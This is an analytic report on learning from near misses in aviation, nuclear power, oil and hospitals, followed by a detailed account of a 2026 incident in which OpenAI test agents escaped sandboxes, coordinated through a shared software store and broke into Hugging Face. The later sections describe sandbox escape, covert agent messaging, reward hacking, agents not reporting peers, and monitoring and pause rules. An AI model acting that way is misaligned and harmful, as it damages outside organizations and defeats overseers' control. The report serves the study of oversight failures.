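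Keeping supervisors out of the process may also help pilots learn. Pilots can learn from a close call by thinking about how they could have reduced the danger. In flight simulator experiments, psychologists found that novice pilots who were accountable to supervisors in an organization were less likely to do this and learned less. They found a similar pattern in pilots' reports of real incidents in a NASA database. The simulator evidence is stronger, because pilots who answer to an employer may differ from other pilots in many ways and may be more careful about what they write down.

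### Which airlines learn

Airline accident rates fell greatly in the second half of the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) contributed. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, reproduce accident rates for individual American airlines. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 9.1 in 1971–75, so most of its improvement came before ASRS existed. Delta's rate barely changed over the same years, then fell from 11.6 to 4.9 in 1976–82. Better aircraft and training could explain either pattern.

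Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997 to find out which experiences help airlines learn. They recorded up to 23 kinds of cause and tested whether the variety of causes in an airline's past predicted its later rate of accidents and incidents. They controlled for factors including the airline's size, age, profits and number of earlier events.

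Airlines whose past events had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how this could happen. One pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In a separate accident within a year, maintenance staff forgot to put the engine covers back on, and the engines lost their oil in flight. Each event on its own seemed to be an individual mistake. When the airline looked for a connection, it found that the pilot and the maintenance staff had both been hurrying to keep departures on time.

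If this explanation is right, an organization that logs the same error repeatedly is at a disadvantage, because repetition makes a threat easier to count but also makes it easier to blame the operator and stop investigating. In the airline data, repeated single-cause events reduced later events of the same simple kind, but not more complicated ones. Haunschild and Sullivan did not observe the investigations, so they could not tell whether airlines were analysing events more deeply or pilots were simply learning from a wider range of mistakes.

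Specialist airlines, which had a narrower range of operations, got most of the benefit of variety. The large carriers showed no such benefit. Their rates fell instead as the industry accumulated miles, perhaps because they had departments that studied other airlines' accidents, or because regulators watched them more closely. But the industry's technology also improves every year as its total miles rise, so this is weaker evidence that large carriers learned from others.

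Organizations may share a warning and still not act on it. Haunschild and Sullivan note that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that Air France had not made them.

### Putting a number on a nuclear near miss

Nuclear operators cannot learn the probability of a meltdown by counting meltdowns. The precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead calculates a conditional probability for each serious event, meaning the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong:

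P(core damage | event) = sum, over every route to core damage, of the chance that all the remaining safeguards on that route fail

Analysts calculate it with a computer model of the plant that contains a failure probability for each pump, generator and human action. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, because it might not work next time. The model then adds up the probabilities of the routes to core damage.

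The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) applies this method to a storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. Winds that probably peaked near 130 mph (210 km/h) damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators supplied its safety equipment. About ten hours later, debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water system, and operators opened a bypass. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours. Nobody was in danger from radiation, and inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance.

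The analysts treated the loss of outside power as certain and the strainer as clogged, and they assumed operators could not restore outside power within 12 hours. They also included the outage of a fire pump that was under maintenance, although workers could have restored it within an hour. The most likely route to core damage required both diesel generators to fail, followed by both steam-driven cooling pumps. That route had a probability of about 0.023%, and all the routes together came to 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. The programme's threshold for calling an event at this plant a precursor was 1.8 in a million, so the estimate for the storm was more than 400 times the threshold.

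The estimate depends heavily on assumptions, which the analysts varied one at a time:

| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.08% |
| The generator with the bypassed strainer is twice as likely to fail while running | 0.15% |
| Staff are five times as likely to make errors with portable backup equipment | 0.19% |
| No portable backup equipment | 0.78% |

NASA's managers also relied on judgement when they replaced the failure record of earlier rockets with a more favourable figure. But the NRC published its assumptions and the effect of changing them, so a critic can dispute a particular number. It also gave staff a formal way to disagree: *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* lists a staff non-concurrence, a written objection, to another of the agency's evaluations of the storm. The NRC then sent the main conclusions to other plants (NRC,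 2021).

The method assesses danger separately from blame, unlike an ordinary inspection record. In a log of violations, the storm would have seemed trivial. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, attributes only 51% of the past decade's precursors to significant inspection findings, so a programme limited to operators' failings would have missed about half of them. The calculation also gives serious events more weight. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk.

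Even so, the programme's summaries may be too reassuring. In 2024, analysts screened 165 event reports, examined 24 events in detail and confirmed nine as precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. Hunter found no significant upward trend in any category over ten years and took this as a sign that operators' risk management and the NRC's oversight were effective. But emergency diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the last three of those years, matching the highest three-year count in the programme's history. The ten-year trend test for generators gave a p-value of 0.2, which is weak evidence of growth but does not prove that the rate was flat.

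The count of 16 also overstates the number of separate failures, which is at most 14. One generator at the Susquehanna plant served two reactors, so its failure counted as two precursors, and a failure at Sequoyah also counted twice. In the same report, Hunter pointed out the recent increase, so the NRC did not overlook it. Whether the agency underrated it depends on what caused the failures, which a trend test can't determine.

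### Learning from launch failures

Launch companies get clearer feedback than nuclear operators, because a satellite either reaches its orbit or doesn't. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, used the orbital launch industry's history to separate the effects of past failures from those of past successes. Organizations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

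These findings suggest that organizations learn more from failures than from successes. Before Challenger, NASA's shuttle programme had many successful missions to learn from but no failed ones. A damaged seal on a successful flight could have taught NASA as much as a failed mission only if managers had treated the damage as a failure.

Failures may lead to improvement partly because they stop production. Insurers and customers want an explanation before the next launch, so engineers get time and money to investigate. They may get neither after a success, even a narrow one. Some organizations also leave the industry after repeated failures, which could make the survivors look like better learners than organizations in general. Since Madsen and Desai measured launch performance, a company in their data could have fixed its rocket without correcting its estimate of the risk.

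### Good injury figures before Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

An oil company can get frequent, clear feedback about *personal safety* (slips, falls and similar injuries) but little about *process safety* (fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances). A refinery may record dozens of injuries a year and no explosions, so injury rates make a convenient target for managers. But measures that prevent these injuries, such as handrails and protective gloves, don't stop a tower from overflowing.

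On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid during a start-up. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as evidence that process safety at its American refineries was acceptable.

BP had evidence of the process hazard. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates major chemical accidents, found that the same stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and that liquid had risen too high in the tower during most start-ups. The refinery had not investigated these events, and its managers were tracking a different count.

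Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to recognize that record, when the well blew out, killing eleven workers. A presidential commission found that another Transocean crew had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea four months earlier, and that the company had not adequately passed on the lessons to the Deepwater Horizon crew. As with United Airlines in 1974, the warning stayed with the group that first received it, but here both groups worked for the same company.

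Deepwater Horizon's injury record was probably genuine, and its crew may have been very good at preventing falls, but it was a mistake to infer from that record that a blowout was unlikely. A more relevant record would show how often a well began to flow unexpectedly, how long the crew took to notice, and whether the equipment for closing it worked when tested. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* now include yearly reports on well control equipment in American offshore drilling. These reports give companies a better basis for judging the threat, but do not show whether companies use them.

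### Why hospital incident counts are poor measures of harm

Hospitals should be able to learn quickly because they treat so many patients. But those patients are already ill, so staff may mistake a death caused by a drug error for the expected course of a disease. Errors also usually harm one patient at a time, without a conspicuous accident like a plane crash that someone has to explain, and the clinicians who make them are not hurt.

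Hospitals' reporting systems can miss far more of this harm than the half that federal inspectors found. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues compared three ways of detecting it at three American hospitals. Together, the three methods found 393 harmful events. Reviewers who searched patients' notes for clues, such as a dose of an antidote, found 354 of them, an automated search of billing data found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four.

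As with near-miss reports at NASA, a higher count of recorded errors in hospitals can be a good sign. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital units in the 1990s, she expected better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to nurses in those units being less afraid to admit mistakes. She studied only a handful of units, so she could not rule out other causes.

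A hospital can track actual harm by having trained reviewers examine a random sample of patient records every month, using the same method each time. Voluntary reports would still be useful because they may explain how a near miss happened when the patient's notes don't mention it.

### Cyber security by sector

Sector figures from the British breaches survey allow a rough test of whether organizations worry about cyber security because of incidents, regulation or their size. DSIT names three sectors that give cyber security a higher priority than businesses overall. The table shows these three, plus one sector with many breaches and one with few.

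| Sector | High priority for senior managers | Board member responsible | Breach or attack in past year | Victim of cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance or insurance | 89% | 54% | 44% | 23% |
| Professional, scientific or technical | 85% | 41% | 54% | 24% |
| Administration or real estate | 83% | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Information and communication | No figure published | 51% | 63% | 22% |
| Retail or wholesale | Below average | 20% | 31% | 12% |
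| All businesses | 72% | 31% | 43% | 19% |

Firms tend to be more concerned in industries where incidents are more common. Across the 12 sectors with figures for both, the correlation between the share of firms with breaches and the share with a board member responsible for security is about 0.5. With so few sectors, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Having such a board member may also help firms detect breaches, which could explain part of the correlation.

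Finance is the clearest exception because it combines the highest priority with an ordinary breach rate. Regulation may explain the difference, since financial firms are required to manage disruption to their systems. But these firms also hold money and sensitive records, so a breach could cost them more even without regulation, and the survey does not separate the two explanations. The 89% figure is probably based on only about 50 firms, so the true share is likely between roughly 77% and 95%.

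Larger businesses also give cyber security higher priority. Some 92% of medium businesses and 100% of large ones called it a high priority, while 30% of businesses with fewer than ten employees called it a low priority. Breaches are also more common among larger businesses, rising from 42% of the smallest to 69% of the largest. Large firms have more staff to deceive, more specialists to notice attacks and more money for defence, so these figures cannot separate the effect of experience on priority from that of resources. Size alone probably does not explain finance's 89%, because the sector would need to contain very few businesses with fewer than ten employees to reach that figure.

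Information and communication firms had the most breaches but are not among the sectors DSIT lists as giving cyber security unusually high priority. The share that fell victim to a cyber crime dropped from 43% to 22% in a year, while the share with any breach or attack was statistically unchanged, at 69% and then 63%. Among firms that noticed an attack, about 62% became victims of a crime in the earlier year and about 35% in the later one. DSIT suggests that defences against the most serious attacks are getting stronger. If so, these firms could reasonably hold their concern steady.

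The drop may also exaggerate the improvement. The latest figure comes from 81 firms, so the true share could be from about 14% to 32%. The previous year's 43% was more than double the average for all businesses, and extreme results in small samples tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Another year of data would help show whether the drop reflects better defences or chance.

Surveys of insider threats are less informative about differences between sectors. CybersecAsia's *Insider threats cited alongside external attacks in terms of severity* (2025) reports a survey by the security company Exabeam, in which 74% of 1,010 cyber security professionals thought their executives underestimated insider threats. That figure pools technology, finance, manufacturing, health care, retail and government, so it can't show whether regulated industries do better. It also reflects the professionals'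 opinion of their executives, not a comparison of the executives' estimates with incident data. In the Asia-Pacific region and Japan, 60% of respondents reported a measurable rise in insider incidents and 69% expected a further increase, so the professionals' own expectations seem to match their experience.

### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

Precursor analysis has the most direct effect on a threat assessment, because it estimates how likely an incident was to end in disaster. The storm at Duane Arnold ended in a safe shutdown with no serious violation, but it ranked in the analysis as one of the two most dangerous events of the decade at American nuclear plants. No comparison with similar regulators has shown that this method prevents accidents, but it does correct the error of treating every incident that ends well as equally harmless. It works only where engineers understand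 a system well enough to list the ways it could lead to disaster.

The evidence for protecting people who report incidents comes from the simulator experiments and from hazards that organizations fixed after ASRS alerts. Neither proves that protection makes official ratings more accurate. A health service could test this by introducing protected reporting in a random half of its hospitals and reviewing patient records in all of them. If protection works, managers' estimates of harm in the hospitals that have it should move closer to what the reviewers find, even as the number of reports rises.

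There is reasonable evidence that organizations benefit from sharing experience. The airline near-miss study found that airlines improved after other airlines' accidents as well as their own. The crashes and blowouts that followed unshared warnings are vivid examples, but they don't show how often sharing works, because nobody counts the shared warnings that went unread.

The evidence that outside investigation helps is mostly correlational. Commercial aviation has an independent investigator and an excellent safety record, but it also has frequent feedback, strict regulation and decades of engineering experience. NASA had a thorough outside investigation after Challenger and still lost Columbia. Independent investigators can reveal what an organization ignored, but if they arrive only after a disaster, they are too late to correct how it rated the threat.

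Evidence that people judge risks better when they share the danger is weaker still. Pilots fly with their passengers, but refinery workers at Texas City and the astronauts on both lost shuttles were also in danger. Any benefit must depend on whether the person who rates the risk would suffer from a mistake, and none of these studies isolates that effect.

Some of these arrangements would be difficult to copy. Barkett and colleagues recommend an independent investigator for AI development, like the one in American aviation, and an "anonymous, no-fault" reporting system modelled on ASRS. But ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous, and its analysts know who filed each report, so they can phone that person. The FAA can also offer reporters leniency because it has the power to punish them. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear their employer than a regulator, so a similar scheme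 would have to protect the engineer's job.

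## The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had first seen signs of trouble in late May. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, released the same day, uses "could have" instead of "should have".

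An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI ran its agents in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers. Many were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they could fetch software from a shared internal store called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

### Messages in the software store

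On 8 May, during a training run, an agent needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the store and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the store.

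By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with the help of information in the notes. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI did not name the team or say how the team classified what it saw or whom it told. Agents kept exchanging messages throughout June.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

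The responders correctly identified the source of the alert but apparently did not discover the administrator rights. They may have thought the activity was harmless because hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the advice. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticized the company for leaving its employees' reasoning out of the technical report.

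### The outage and the restart

The problem first appeared as an outage late on 4 July, when agents were using the store so heavily that it stopped working. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorized administrator account and add-ons that could run commands on the store. They opened a security incident, took the store offline, preserved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials.

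OpenAI paused several evaluations while it rebuilt the store, blocked the route to administrator rights and stopped giving new agents the shared credentials. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These repairs made sense for a software fault, but they did not address why agents with separate tasks had been cooperating to take over the store. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had described it on 27 June. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

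The rebuild cleared the message board but could not undo what the models had learned. During the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet, OpenAI had trained the model that later led the attack. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and by that afternoon agents had found a new way to leave messages in the store.

The restart also greatly increased exposure. OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents independently had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is

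1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

Once agents could share what they found, one agent's success could help many others. Even if the sandbox had held in a few hundred earlier runs, OpenAI could have inferred little from that about how well it would hold in this one.

### The attack and the outside investigation

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

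OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

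Most agents in the evaluation never joined the board. Those that did were usually stuck on an impossible task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. On average, an unsolved task came up roughly 50 times as often as one of the others.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. Early accounts held that the agents were looking for an answer key, but they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours of finding one another. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

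Some agents recognized that the activity was outside their task and declined to take part, but none told a human. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent even briefly considered doing so. OpenAI therefore could not rely on the agents to report one another and needed its own monitoring.

The investigation has several limits:

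- The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later.
- They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These excluded the earlier events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the company's response.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their published findings. They stated that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they marked, one of which concerned how the main model was trained and used.
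- They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught a number of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The findings on scale are probably sound despite these limits. The investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. They did not take payment from OpenAI.

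They reported much less about the missed warnings. They read one transcript from 26 June, which showed an agent finding an earlier message board, but they did not investigate why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June or approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI is almost the only source for those decisions. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but it also has a legal interest in how people judge its conduct.

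### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the store. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

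Even then, OpenAI treated the alert as a problem in its own network. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. The two companies then realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems.

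OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" but came to see it as a case of misalignment. The distinction affects the remedy. A security team can fix the vulnerability an intruder used and expect the danger to fall, but if a model tends to look for vulnerabilities whenever it gets stuck, fixing one doesn't remove that tendency.

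### How training rewarded the behaviour

OpenAI trained these models partly by *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. If the grader checks only the result, a model can earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a test website, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent took control of the computer running the site, changed the time and was also rewarded. Each reward made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks.

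Broken tasks made this worse. OpenAI tries to repair them, but there are so many tasks that it always misses some. An agent that admits a task is impossible may earn nothing, while one that breaks the rules may earn full marks.

After the attack, OpenAI searched its old training logs for this behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside the limits of their task. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. As with the cyber incidents in New Zealand, anyone tracking only the total would have missed the increase in severity.

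The size of these increases is uncertain because OpenAI had tuned its search to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack. If agents cheated in different ways earlier in training, the search could have missed those cases and exaggerated the rise. Still, the examples show directly that training rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI had the logs before the attack but had not yet counted the cases in them.

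### Which warnings justified a stop

The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time because of hindsight bias. A fair judgement depends on what people had seen and what they would have had to give up to respond cautiously.

| Signal | Time before the breach | What people at OpenAI knew | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notes, 12–13 May | 60 days | Apparently nothing | Better monitoring |
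| Message board and internet access, about 26 May | 46 days | One team had seen both | Block the access, tell security staff and look for other cases |
| Network scan, 27 June | 14 days | Responders had traced it to agents using a message board | Stop the evaluation |
| Compromised store, 5 July | 6 days | Responders had found unauthorized administrator access | Keep evaluations paused until someone could explain the agents' behaviour |

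An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, thinks OpenAI could have prevented the attack by catching the agents in mid-May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) describes his evidence that agents used two accounts on Hugging Face to send it unusual files, starting on 13 May. Neither he nor OpenAI found a link between these files and the July attack. Catching the agents then would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on the discovery. OpenAI's own staff saw similar behaviour two weeks later, and the company still failed to prevent the attack.

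The late-May sighting justified a response, but not necessarily a halt to all training. OpenAI regards reward hacking as a constant problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. If it had stopped training whenever an agent cheated, it could hardly have trained a model. But internet access from a sandbox that was supposed to have none is a containment failure whatever the agent's purpose, and the team could have recognized it without foreseeing an attack on another company.

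The case for stopping was much stronger on 27 June. Responders knew that agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network and using a shared service to communicate and move around. Stopping the evaluation would have delayed a measurement, but letting it run risked further intrusion by agents with proven hacking skills. Stopping it would probably also have led responders to examine the store more closely, and they might have found the administrator rights after one day instead of nine. The attack might still have happened, since later agents could have found other routes.

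OpenAI paused its evaluations in early July but restarted them too soon. Responders had preserved the store's contents, including messages in which agents shared credentials and techniques. Even a sample of these messages would have shown that the agents were working together. OpenAI could then have restarted with a few hundred closely monitored agents. That would have been a weak test of the sandbox for the reasons above, but it would have limited the damage and might have shown whether agents still tried to communicate.

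Monitoring could have given another warning after the restart. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI developed these monitors further after studying the attack, so the ones it could have deployed in July might not have performed as well.

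Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI another reason to check its own logs, because the intruder was a group of AI agents and OpenAI had recently found agents exceeding their limits. A check at that point would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have protected OpenAI's own systems from the intrusion on 19 July.

OpenAI has not published an estimate, made before the attack, of how likely its agents were to escape, so it is harder to say whether it underrated the threat in the sense used here. The decision to restart implies that someone judged the risk acceptable. If that person knew about the message board and the earlier internet access, they probably underrated the threat. If not, the organization had data that supported a higher estimate, but the data had not reached that person.

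### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind the attack by 23 July, apart from one version that it found and stopped six days later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model.

The attack's role in OpenAI's other delays is less clear. In early August the company slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI then announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber risk "Critical", a level at which its own policy required a pause. A week later, however, it cited both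 the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for the safeguards, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI's new incident response rules address the failures more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

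On 27 June, staff confirmed that the alert was real but let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, confirming a severe alert would be a reason to pause. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff should have paused the evaluation by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before agents read the stored secrets.

The rule depends on someone classifying an alert as severe, the step that failed in May and June. OpenAI plans to write down which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. Those criteria would cover the earlier warnings. But if harmless events often meet them, tired responders may learn to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI's plan doesn't include an expected rate of false alarms.

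OpenAI also promised to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The restart on 7 July already had approval, so naming the approver will help only if that person is also told what other teams have observed. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also developing graders that address the cause of the behaviour by rewarding agents for stopping when a task is broken. The monitoring and pause rules limit the damage if the graders fail.

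OpenAI has decided for itself how much to publish about its decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies to models that a company has put on the market, and the main model in this attack was never for sale. American officials have opened several inquiries, including those by a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn investigators against focusing on the models' behaviour at the expense of management's decisions. The public record already has that imbalance, since it includes thousands of messages between agents but no account of what staff discussed before they restarted the evaluations.

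## What the research predicts about AI developers, and how far the record agrees

Studies of NASA, airlines and risk registers suggest how AI developers will treat early signs of *misalignment*, which is when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The table lists five predictions. It also lists what would count against each one, because most of the relevant AI incidents have already happened and people who look for a match afterwards will usually find one.

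| Prediction | Basis in earlier research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will take reassurance from incidents that cause no harm | Near-miss experiments; shuttle seals | A developer responds to a harmless incident by raising its threat assessment or tightening a safeguard |
| Limits that a developer once treated as firm will loosen | NASA's reviews of seal erosion | Revisions follow new safety evidence and mostly tighten the limits |
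| Warnings will stall between teams | Vaughan's structural secrecy | Warnings quickly reach people who can stop the work, and they act |
| Ratings will stay flat while incidents multiply | Risk registers and surveys | Ratings rise along with the incidents |
| Outsiders will rate the threat higher than developers do | Comparative optimism; NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 | Independent reviewers who see the developer's data arrive at the same rating or a lower one |

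The attack on Hugging Face fits several of these predictions. But it is one case, and investigators studied it closely because it ended badly, so the wider record is a fairer test.

### Four counts of AI incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and tried to hide what it had done. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the total would keep growing even if agents' behavior were improving.

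In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and publishing cases of misalignment, along with six reports, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). In one case, an agent uploaded files to the internet so it could cite them as a source. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. Agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched the logs from then more thoroughly.

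Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in July that Claude had broken into three outside organizations during tests of its hacking skills. Its staff found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August they came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found nothing else as severe.

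The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the only count with a clear measure of exposure. In late July it ran 122 tests of hacking ability, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' usual blocks on hacking switched off. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 tests according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore accounts for the remaining test, out of 35, and the other 44 tests had none. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten tests only about 2% of the time.

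| Source | Count | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | 44 incidents | Unknown |
| OpenAI's disclosures to 16 October | 19 cases | Unknown |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 incidents | About 141,000 transcripts |
| AISI's tests | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs |

AISI's figures give a rate of about 1 in 12, while Anthropic's first search gives about 1 in 47,000. The two rates measure different things. AISI connected its agents to the internet in every run, whereas Anthropic searched transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. AISI also counted violations less serious than breaking into a company. Neither rate describes ordinary use, where the developers' safeguards are switched on.

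### Did the rate rise, or only the disclosure?

Some of the apparent rise comes from the late disclosure or discovery of earlier incidents. Anthropic had disclosed none of these break-ins before 30 July and four by 9 September, but the earliest had happened in January. The earliest known attempts by agents to probe outside websites at first dated from May. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, then used public web records to trace such attempts back to early March, and possibly to November 2025, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

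The usual way to check whether a rise in incidents reflects better detection is to compare severe incidents with trivial ones. This works poorly for AI developers because they can overlook severe incidents too. Anthropic missed a break-in for about seven months, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. A rise in known severe incidents could therefore also reflect better searching.

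OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its published cases. The company cautions that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". The best evidence of a real increase is still the rise in serious unauthorized messages that OpenAI found when it searched its old training logs, though that search had the limits already described.

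Exposure has probably grown too. A list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the incident rate is rising or falling, although the worst known incidents have become more serious.

### How developers explained their incidents

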